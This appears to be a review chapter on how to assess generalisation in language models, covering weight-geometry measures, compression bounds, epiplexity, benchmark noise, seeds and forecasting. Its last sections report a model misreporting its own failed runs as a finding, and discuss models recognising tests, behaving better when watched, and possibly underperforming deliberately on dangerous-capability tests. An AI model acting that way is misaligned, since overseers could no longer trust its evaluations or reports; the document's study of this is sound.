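Nagarsekar and colleagues trained small networks, not language models, to predict properties of molecules, the fitness of protein variants and responses to drugs. In each repetition, they trained 48 networks with different settings and picked one by its validation loss, by its flatness (measured by the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction), or by a measure that takes less computation, based on the size of its activations (the numbers a network produces as it processes an input). They expected the last two to help most where validation loss was unreliable.

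That didn't happen. On the molecules, validation loss ranked the networks fairly well, and the activation measure chose networks that were about as good. On a protein task called Hydrophobic Core, validation loss did not usefully rank the networks (its correlation with the loss on the new variants was −0.10). The average correlation between predicted and true fitness was 0.320 for networks chosen by validation loss, 0.303 for those chosen by the activation measure, 0.229 for those chosen by flatness and 0.312 for those chosen at random.

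In this task, every new variant was fitter than the fittest one in the training data, so the networks had to extrapolate. Among networks with the same architecture, those at sharper minima tended to do better on the new variants (absolute rank correlation 0.76). Choosing the flattest network would therefore tend to select one that extrapolates poorly.

The activation measure contained some information about the gap but didn't lead to consistently better choices. On the molecules, its correlation with the gap was about 0.16 to 0.35 after Nagarsekar and colleagues controlled for architecture and learning rate.

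The flatness measure clearly outperformed validation loss only on a set of enzyme variants, where it chose a network with a lower squared error in all 20 repetitions. This result was misleading because 99.8% of the units in the typical network it chose had stopped responding to any input, so the output was almost the same for every variant. A network that has learned almost nothing can be very flat, and here a nearly constant prediction happened to give a low error.

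The evidence from chemistry is closer to language modelling. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) describes transformers trained to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as text. Sagawa and Kojima saved 17 checkpoints of a model with 4.9 million parameters over four passes through the data, then measured the Hessian trace and performance on 36 prediction tasks.

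The trace fell almost steadily, along with the pretraining loss. Performance after fine-tuning levelled off early, and linear probes, which leave the model's weights unchanged, tended to do worse as pretraining went on. Flatter checkpoints could perform better or worse after fine-tuning, depending on the task. Each checkpoint has only one trace, so the trace can't identify the best checkpoint for each task when tasks peak at different times.

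Sagawa and Kojima also tried a measure that compares the gradients of the pretraining objective with those of the task. It changed in a similar way on every task and was not a reliable guide either. They suggest testing candidate checkpoints on a small validation set from the target task, but this requires choosing a task, which these measures were meant to avoid.

These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that, among models with equal pretraining loss, flatter ones transferred better. In the chemical models, the loss and the trace fell together, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. But the experiment does show that flatness is a poor way to choose a checkpoint from an ordinary training run.

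### The geometry of 108 language models

Other measures describe how a model uses the dimensions available to it. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, concentrated on the unembedding matrix, the table of weights that turns the model's final internal vector into a score for every token. Its singular values describe how strongly it acts along each of a set of separate directions. If p_k is the k-th singular value's share of their total, the effective rank is

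exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one makes up 99% of their sum, the effective rank is 1.06, because the matrix acts almost entirely along one direction. Earlier studies of the Pythia models linked a low effective rank to poor performance.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models with 4 million to 75 million parameters on The Pile, varying the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. They measured loss on held-out text from The Pile and on code in 100 programming languages. The table shows how effective rank was related to each loss.

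| | Loss on The Pile | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Rank correlation after controlling for the training settings | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Extra variation explained, beyond model size, data and compute | −0.3% | −0.4% |

Most of the strong relationship in the first row comes from the way the models were built. Developers already know a model's size and training settings, so effective rank is useful for prediction only if it improves on predictions made from these. The negative values in the last row mean that adding effective rank made predictions for left-out models slightly worse. Four other geometric measures added at most 2.9 percentage points.

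Batch size is one training setting that can produce such a correlation. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the loss fell only up to a point and then rose. Models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

In-distribution loss predicted the loss on code much better, and the relationship was nearly linear. But this is a fairly easy test of out-of-distribution prediction, because GitHub code is one of the largest parts of The Pile. After fine-tuning on Python code, neither effective rank nor pretraining loss reliably predicted performance.

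Kulkarni and colleagues also found a counterexample to the idea that a low effective rank causes small models to get worse late in training. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training as its effective rank dropped sharply. An OLMo model of the same size, trained on less data with small batches, had a low effective rank but no rise in loss. They recommend using geometry to understand training, not to choose models or decide when to stop. The clearest practical signal was that, among the smallest models, those with a very low rank lost much more performance when their weights were stored with fewer bits.

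### The same measure at different layers

Wen and colleagues tried to use activations and gradients to predict the sudden swings they had found on conflict items. They calculated several complexity measures, including a version of effective rank, at every layer and compared them with the probability of the correct answer across pretraining checkpoints. If simpler solutions generalise better, that probability should be higher when the activation rank is lower.

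Instead, the sign depended on the layer. On one dataset, activation rank had a correlation of +0.65 with performance at one layer and −0.67 at another. Even within a single layer, some checkpoints that did well had a high rank and others a low one. Gradient similarity, which Chen and colleagues had used in their work on Nexus, was no more consistent. On another dataset, its correlation was +0.40 at one layer and −0.95 at another. (Here it compared the gradients of individual test items, not of pretraining sources.)

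Some of these correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. For each measure, Wen and colleagues reported the layers with the strongest positive and negative correlations. Averaged over 14 datasets, these correlations were 0.35 to 0.56 in absolute value. But a random measure reached 0.4 when they chose its best layer the same way, because with many layers, one is likely to fit well by chance. A developer choosing a checkpoint would have to know in advance which layer to use and whether a high or low value was better.

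### A bound on expected loss

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the gap between training loss and expected loss. Classical bounds get weaker as a model gets more parameters, so they don't explain well why large models succeed. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that accounts for how far a model can be compressed.

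The idea is that a model needs room to store the accidental details of its training text. If it can be written down in few bits compared with the amount of text, it can't have memorised many of those details, so most of what it learned should also hold for new text. The bound, which holds with high probability, is

R ≤ R_train + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + Q

R_train is the model's training loss. R is the expected loss of a slightly altered version of the model, with its weights rounded to b bits each and its predictions mixed with a little uniform guessing. V is the size of the vocabulary. C is the compressed size of the model in nats per training token, approximately

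C = (N/D) × b × ln 2

for N parameters and D training tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per weight, C is about 0.10. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the terms are then roughly:

| Term | What it accounts for | Size in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | The model's compressed size, multiplied by the loss of random guessing | 1.1 |
| Σ√C | Unpredictable variation in the loss between tokens, measured by Σ | 0.03 |
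| √(2C) | Mixing in uniform guesses, which prevents an unlimited loss on any token | 0.5 |
| Q | The rise in training loss from rounding the weights | 0.1 |

The total is about 1.7 nats (Finzi and colleagues round C up to 1/9 and get 1.8). With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound guarantees an expected loss below about 4, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. The guarantee is meaningful but loose, since the observed gap after a single pass through the data is close to zero.

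Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia checkpoints of different sizes, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The loss variation Σ fell roughly as 0.27 + 8,337/N^0.54, from 0.46 at 410 million parameters to 0.31 at 6.9 billion. The loss added by rounding the weights also fell. But with a fixed number of bits per weight, C stays the same, so the two largest terms don't shrink. At the 4 bits per weight used here, those terms add up to about 2 nats at every size, and much of the improvement in the bound comes from the lower training loss.

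A different estimate of the compressed size gives a stronger result. Someone with a copy of the untrained model could reconstruct the trained one by repeating the training, if they received the text in compressed form. The extra code length needed along the way, compared with compressing the same text using the finished model, gives an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed:

information in the model ≈ the sum over training tokens of (loss when the token first appeared − loss of the final model on it)

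This is the area between the training curve and the final loss. If the loss follows the Chinchilla formula, the area grows as D^(1−β), more slowly than the data, so C falls as D^(−β). With β = 0.37, ten times as much data would reduce C by more than half, and every term that contains C would shrink. At the sizes of the Pythia models, this version of the bound is looser than the one based on rounding. Finzi and colleagues estimate that it becomes tighter only at about 20 to 30 billion parameters.

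The bound is a theorem, but the claim that it tightens with size relies on measured trends and on the Chinchilla formula continuing to hold. The bound also covers less than the paper's title might suggest. It limits how much the average loss would rise if every context in the training text stayed the same and each next token were drawn again from the same distribution. It doesn't cover text from other sources, accuracy on tasks, or the quality of longer passages that the model writes.

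The bound isn't designed for choosing between models. Two models with the same size, data and number of bits per weight have the same C, so most of the difference between their bounds comes from their training losses. Training longer on new text reduces C. At 3,000 tokens per parameter, as in the longest OLMo-1B run, the two largest terms would total less than 0.05 nats. Yet the checkpoint from that run did worse after instruction tuning than one with less pretraining, which the bound doesn't predict.

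### Epiplexity: separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the area under the loss curve and above the final loss differently, to estimate how much a model can learn from a dataset. They think this matters for transfer to other data. The final loss measures only what the model still can't predict, so two models trained on different datasets can have the same final loss even though one had to learn far more to reach it.

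They define epiplexity in terms of the best short description of the data. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Regularities worth describing go into the program, and everything else counts as noise.

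The time limit means that the same data can be noise to one observer and structured to another. A secure pseudorandom generator, for example, turns a short random seed into a long string of digits. With unlimited time, a short program could try every seed and find the pattern, but no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing. For an observer with limited compute, the string therefore has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

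Finzi and colleagues illustrated the difference with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. They trained transformers to predict the row after 48 steps. The loss quickly fell to its minimum with rule 15, didn't fall at all with rule 30, and kept falling slowly with rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns. The three rules are equally simple to write down, but only rule 54 produced data with high epiplexity.

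Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice researchers use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the training curve. In this invented example, each dataset has 4 billion tokens, and the middle columns show the average loss in nats during each billion:

| Data | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Final loss | Area above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated phrase | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 billion nats |
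| Random tokens | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary text | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 billion nats |

The repeated phrase has the lowest loss and the random tokens the highest, but a model can learn almost nothing from either.

The estimate is a heuristic, because a badly chosen learning rate could make the loss fall more slowly to the same final value, which would increase the area without the model learning anything more. Researchers therefore have to tune each run well before comparing datasets. Finzi and colleagues also describe a more rigorous method, which trains a second model on text generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. This method is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the area method. The area method gave values several times higher, but the two mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

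Some evidence links higher epiplexity to better transfer. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the position followed by the moves. The second order had a higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on it solved chess puzzles about as well as models trained on the first order, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Choosing the order with the lower loss would therefore have meant choosing the one that transferred less well. However, the experiment compares only two versions of one dataset, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure and not whether that structure is relevant.

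A model that absorbs less information per token has a tighter bound, whereas the case for epiplexity is that absorbing more helps. These claims are compatible because they concern different data. The bound applies to new text from the training source, where stored information may be a sign of memorising. Absorbing more is supposed to help with other data, where some of that information may be reusable.

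### Choosing training data by epiplexity

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also proposed the measure, tested this idea more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest parts of The Pile, such as arXiv papers and Wikipedia, and tested each model on seven tasks without fine-tuning. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy, while the size of the model's weights had no correlation with it.

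With only five datasets, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0 to 0.99. A stricter comparison would be with the five models' losses on one shared text, since developers could measure those just as easily.

Su and colleagues then turned epiplexity into a method for choosing data, called EpiSelect. During training, it fits a scaling law to the loss on each source and estimates how much epiplexity another token from that source would add. If the sources don't affect one another, the estimate is

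α × (L − ε)

where L is the current loss on the source, ε is its fitted floor and α is its scaling exponent. A source of pure noise has a high loss but no distance left to its floor, so its value is zero. The full version also allows training on one source to lower the loss on another. EpiSelect then draws more text from the sources with the highest values.

They compared it with no selection and with ADO, an earlier method that favours sources whose loss is falling quickly. The training data came from the Common Pile, a collection of openly available text from 30 sources. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten tasks and three training runs.

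| Data selection | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

EpiSelect did no better than ADO at the smaller size, where the difference was well within the variation between runs. At the larger size, it led by 0.5 points, which was more than that variation but still small. These tests measure transfer to tasks, although Su and colleagues describe them as out-of-distribution generalisation. The results also show that epiplexity can help to choose training data, which is different from choosing between finished models.

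The choice of benchmark made a large difference. Su and colleagues first tried The Pile. In their version, 41% of the tokens came from Common Crawl web pages. A model trained only on those pages did better than one trained on ADO's selection from all the sources. A method could therefore score well on that benchmark just by selecting more web pages, whether or not it correctly measured how much the model could learn from each source.

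## Designing an evaluation that can support the claim

Measures taken from the weights don't yet choose models better than validation loss does, so evidence about generalisation still has to come from tests that somebody picks. The choice can decide the result, as it did for data selection on The Pile. A good design limits this problem, mostly by making the choices before anyone knows the scores:

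1. State the claim and the kind of new data it covers.
2. Choose the tests, the scoring and the result that would count against the claim.
3. Compare models that have the same held-out loss.
4. Repeat the comparison with other random seeds and neighbouring checkpoints.
5. Fit any trend on small models, write down a forecast for a larger one, then train the larger one.
6. Report every task and subgroup as well as the average.

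### The claim and the tests

"Model B generalises better than Model A" is too vague to test. B might do better on new sources only because its loss is lower, or it might do better than its loss predicts (effective robustness). The claim also has to specify how the data changes, because robustness to new wording is little evidence of robustness to a new source or an attacker. A testable claim would be "After training on web pages, B answers questions about court rulings more accurately than other models with the same loss."

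Fixing the tests in advance matters because there are so many to choose from. If a team compares two equally good models on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one benchmark shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

When no existing benchmark fits the claim, a team can write validation text aimed at the ability it cares about. *SuperValid*, from Ant Group, did this for 16 benchmarks, sorted into six domains such as basic maths and code completion. A language model extracted the concepts behind the benchmark questions, and a search found web passages about them. A second model discarded irrelevant passages, and the first rewrote the rest as explanations and worked questions, producing 86,102 samples. An S-shaped curve then converted a model's loss on each domain's samples into a predicted average score.

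The mean squared error was 0.00151, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. In the knowledge domain the typical error was 2.6 points, compared with 4.8 for the web passages before rewriting and 8.5 for the benchmark questions with their answers filled in. When the researchers changed the data mixture halfway through a run of 2 trillion tokens, the relationship between ordinary validation loss and scores jumped, but the relationship between the new loss and scores continued smoothly. This makes the rewritten text useful for comparing models trained on different data.

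These errors measure how well a curve fits existing results, which is easier than predicting the results of new models. The validation text also comes from the benchmarks whose scores it is used to predict, so a close fit is no evidence about abilities those benchmarks leave out. A claim about generalisation needs a final test on questions that were not used to write the validation text.

### Tests that can tell models apart

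Some benchmarks are too noisy to rank the models in question. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to check which ones. The team trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, although they stopped most of the repeat runs early. They then measured how often small models correctly predict which of two corpora will produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Ranking the corpora by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten tasks gave the right answer for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each 150-million-parameter model needed about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model.

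The result varied greatly by task. On ARC-Easy, small models gave useful rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but on BoolQ, almost nothing less than a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model beat guessing.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used these models and others to find out why, with 30 benchmarks in all. They defined two quantities for each benchmark:

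signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation ÷ mean, across the last few checkpoints of one model

Neither signal nor noise alone was related to how often small models ranked the corpora correctly, but the ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks. The table shows this ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and the share of corpus pairs that 150-million-parameter models ranked correctly. It gives both for the usual score and for a form of task loss, the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte.

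| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, task loss | Correct rankings, usual score | Correct rankings, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

On the usual GSM8K score, the best and worst of the 25 models differed by only about 1.2 times the standard deviation of a single model's score from one checkpoint to the next. With that score, small models predicted the ranking slightly worse than chance.

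The last column counts a ranking as correct if the small and large models agree on task loss, not accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues found that the small models' probabilities for correct answers also predicted the large models' accuracy on two programming tests, but not on two maths tests, one of them GSM8K. A team that switches to task loss may therefore predict the large models' ranking on task loss reliably and still not know which will be more accurate.

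Heineman and colleagues also tried dropping noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised the share of correct rankings by 2.6 points. They suggest that a low ratio can be a sign of bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects known to have many errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about 7 would be expected by chance, so the evidence is weak. Dropping subjects is also risky when testing a claim about generalisation, because the claim may fail on one of the dropped subjects. A team that drops subjects should choose them using models other than the ones it is comparing.

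### Equal loss and equal tuning

Matching the models on loss rules out the simplest explanation for B's better scores, that B predicts all text slightly better. The models should be finished runs, not checkpoints from the middle of longer ones. If the training data differ, the team should match the models on more than one kind of text, because models with equal loss on web pages can have different losses on code.

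Uneven tuning can also produce a false winner. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on one with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. The law was rough with 64 combinations and accurate only with 256.

Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team would have to try about 36 settings at the smaller size and 9 at the larger to have a 95% chance of finding one that close. This is a loose standard, because 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.3 nats per token, far more than the differences most comparisons depend on. If a researcher tries 50 settings for a new method and 5 for the old one,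 the new method may look better only because of the extra search.

### Seeds and neighbouring checkpoints

In *DataDecide*, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models trained on some corpora had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 2 points on most tasks. At 2 points, the difference between single runs of two models has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. Averaging three runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.6 points.

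Each extra seed requires another full training run, while late checkpoints come from a run already done. To see whether checkpoints could stand in for seeds, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. The more a benchmark's scores varied between late checkpoints, the more they also varied between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). Evaluators can therefore use checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks, but comparing two models still requires several seeds, because all the checkpoints of one run share the same starting weights and data order, and any effect these had on the scores.

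Averaging scores over late checkpoints can make model rankings more accurate. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models ranged over 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the last few scores of both the small and the large models, correct rankings on the 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Accuracy on conflict items can swing by 80 points, so they need checkpoints from a much longer stretch of training.

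### Forecasts for larger and later models

A forecast made before training the larger model is better evidence than a trend found afterwards, which can usually be explained somehow. The forecast should also be of the measure in the claim, since a correct forecast of loss does not show that anything else improved.

More elaborate forecasting doesn't always help. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small model sizes, and for the same compute, none chose between corpora better than ranking models of a single size. In principle, a fitted law can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't. The observed curves did cross often, but noise made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

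Forecasting far beyond the data is a bigger difficulty. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent sets of small runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, because each set gave a different estimate of the loss floor. They then compared two transformer designs, one that rescales the network's internal numbers before each block and one that does so after. The "before" design did better at the sizes they trained. In the forecasts, the "after" design eventually overtook it if each design had its own fitted floor, but never did if they shared one. The long-range forecast therefore depended on an assumption about the floor that they couldn't test with small runs. A forecast for a moderately larger size, checked with an actual run, is more convincing than a curve extended a thousandfold.

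Forecasts can also become less accurate over time, as developers find better methods. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below after fine-tuning and similar training. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

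An error of two percentage points is larger than it sounds when the boundary is meant to have 98% of models below it. If 96% of new models are below the boundary, then 4% are above it, twice as many as intended, and if 100% are below, the boundary may be far too high. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. On the hardest MATH problems the boundary kept rising, so forecasts from older models were too low. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods. The results are evidence that the relationship lasts for a few months on some tasks, but not that it extends to larger models.

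### Results by task and by group

A model can lead on an average of many benchmarks and still trail on a particular kind of task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone choosing a model to write software would want the software engineering comparison.

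Diaz and Madaio (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, which is that the metric a scaling law relates to size may not match how different groups of people judge quality. As datasets grow and more people use the models, more communities are involved, so the metric is more likely to leave out some of their values. The communities' values can also conflict, in which case no single metric would suit everyone.

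Breaking the score down by group only partly answers this. If a chatbot's graders reward short, blunt replies and a model learns to give them, its score rises for users in every country, including those where most people find such replies rude, because the breakdown applies the same metric to everyone. To find the problem, the team would have to ask people from each group to judge the replies. Diaz and Madaio make a conceptual argument and don't estimate how often this happens. Their argument applies more to open-ended writing than to school arithmetic, where people mostly agree on the answer.

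### An example with two models

Suppose a team trains two models with 1 billion parameters each on the same 20 billion tokens of web text. Model A uses the standard optimiser and Model B uses a new one the team has designed. A's held-out loss is 2.53 and B's is 2.51. The team says that B generalises better, meaning that it will answer four-option questions about documents from four new sources more accurately than a standard model with the same loss. The team decides in advance that 2 percentage points is the smallest advantage worth claiming.

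A and B have different losses, so comparing them wouldn't test this. The team therefore trains a third model, A+, with the standard optimizer and enough extra text to match B's final loss of 2.51. This takes about 17% more tokens, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. The team tunes both optimizers equally and trains each model with three seeds.

Model A averages 44.0%. The three runs of A+ score 44.2%, 45.1% and 45.7%, an average of 45.0%, so the fall of 0.02 in the loss is worth about 1 point. Here are three possible results for B, assuming a similar spread between its runs:

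| B's average | Lead over A | Lead over A+ | 95% interval for the lead over A+ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.2% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 to 5.1 | Supports the claim |
| 46.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 | −0.6 to 3.2 | Undecided |
| 44.6% | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.3 to 1.5 | Refutes a lead of 2 points or more |

B beats A in every row, so without A+ the team could have reported an improvement each time. In the middle row, training each model twelve times instead of three would shrink the interval to about 0.7 points either side, if the spread stayed the same. The intervals cover only random variation between training runs, so the team should also check how much the lead changes when it resamples the questions.

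Even the result in the top row may support only a narrower claim. B's lead of 3.2 points could be an average of +7.0 on court rulings, +5.0 on medical leaflets, +4.8 on technical manuals and −4.0 on forum posts by people writing in a second language. The team could then claim better generalisation to the first three sources, but would have to report that B does worse on the fourth.

Suppose the team also wants to claim that the advantage grows with size. In smaller versions, the lead at equal loss was 1.0 point at 125 million parameters, 1.7 at 250 million and 2.4 at 500 million. With the 3.2 at 1 billion, the lead grows by about 0.7 points per doubling, so the team forecasts a lead of about 4.6 at 4 billion. If the lead at 4 billion turns out to be 4.1, the forecast was good. If it is 0.8, the result at 1 billion still stands, but the claim about growth has failed.

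### Benchmark scores and real work

Even a careful comparison covers only the behaviour it samples. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons and then differ on an input nobody tested. Tests also tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of what people want models to do.

Epoch AI has tried to measure this gap with its own work. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The grading used the standards Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of these standards on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

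The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark of short questions would probably not catch that mistake.

A model can lead on benchmarks without meeting the standard for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None of these newer models met the employee standard either, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

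Epoch's tasks are few and all come from one organisation, so they don't show how the models would do at other kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A claim about "real work" therefore has to specify the kind of work, just as a claim about generalisation has to specify the change in the data.

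### Models that recognise a test

Every behavioural test relies on the assumption that a model acts the same way when nobody is testing it, and that assumption is getting harder to defend. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), lists among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra did.

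An invented example shows how this could distort a result. A model gives harmful answers to 10% of a certain kind of request in ordinary use, but it recognises 60% of the test prompts as tests and always behaves well on those. The measured failure rate is therefore 4%. If a later version is just as harmful but recognises 90% of the prompts, the measured rate falls to 1% and the model looks four times safer.

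In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) applies this worry to the card's other results. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and he argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground if the tests are becoming more misleading. He also worries that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Both are possible, but a rise in signs of awareness doesn't show how much the awareness changed the scores. The effect could also be larger than the visible signs suggest, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

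Recognising the test probably distorts a model's results less on a maths benchmark, where it still has to solve the problem, than on a test of honesty or restraint. Researchers can estimate the effect by making the same test harder to recognise, for example by rebuilding it from real users' requests, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, that is some reassurance, provided the model didn't recognise the new version too.
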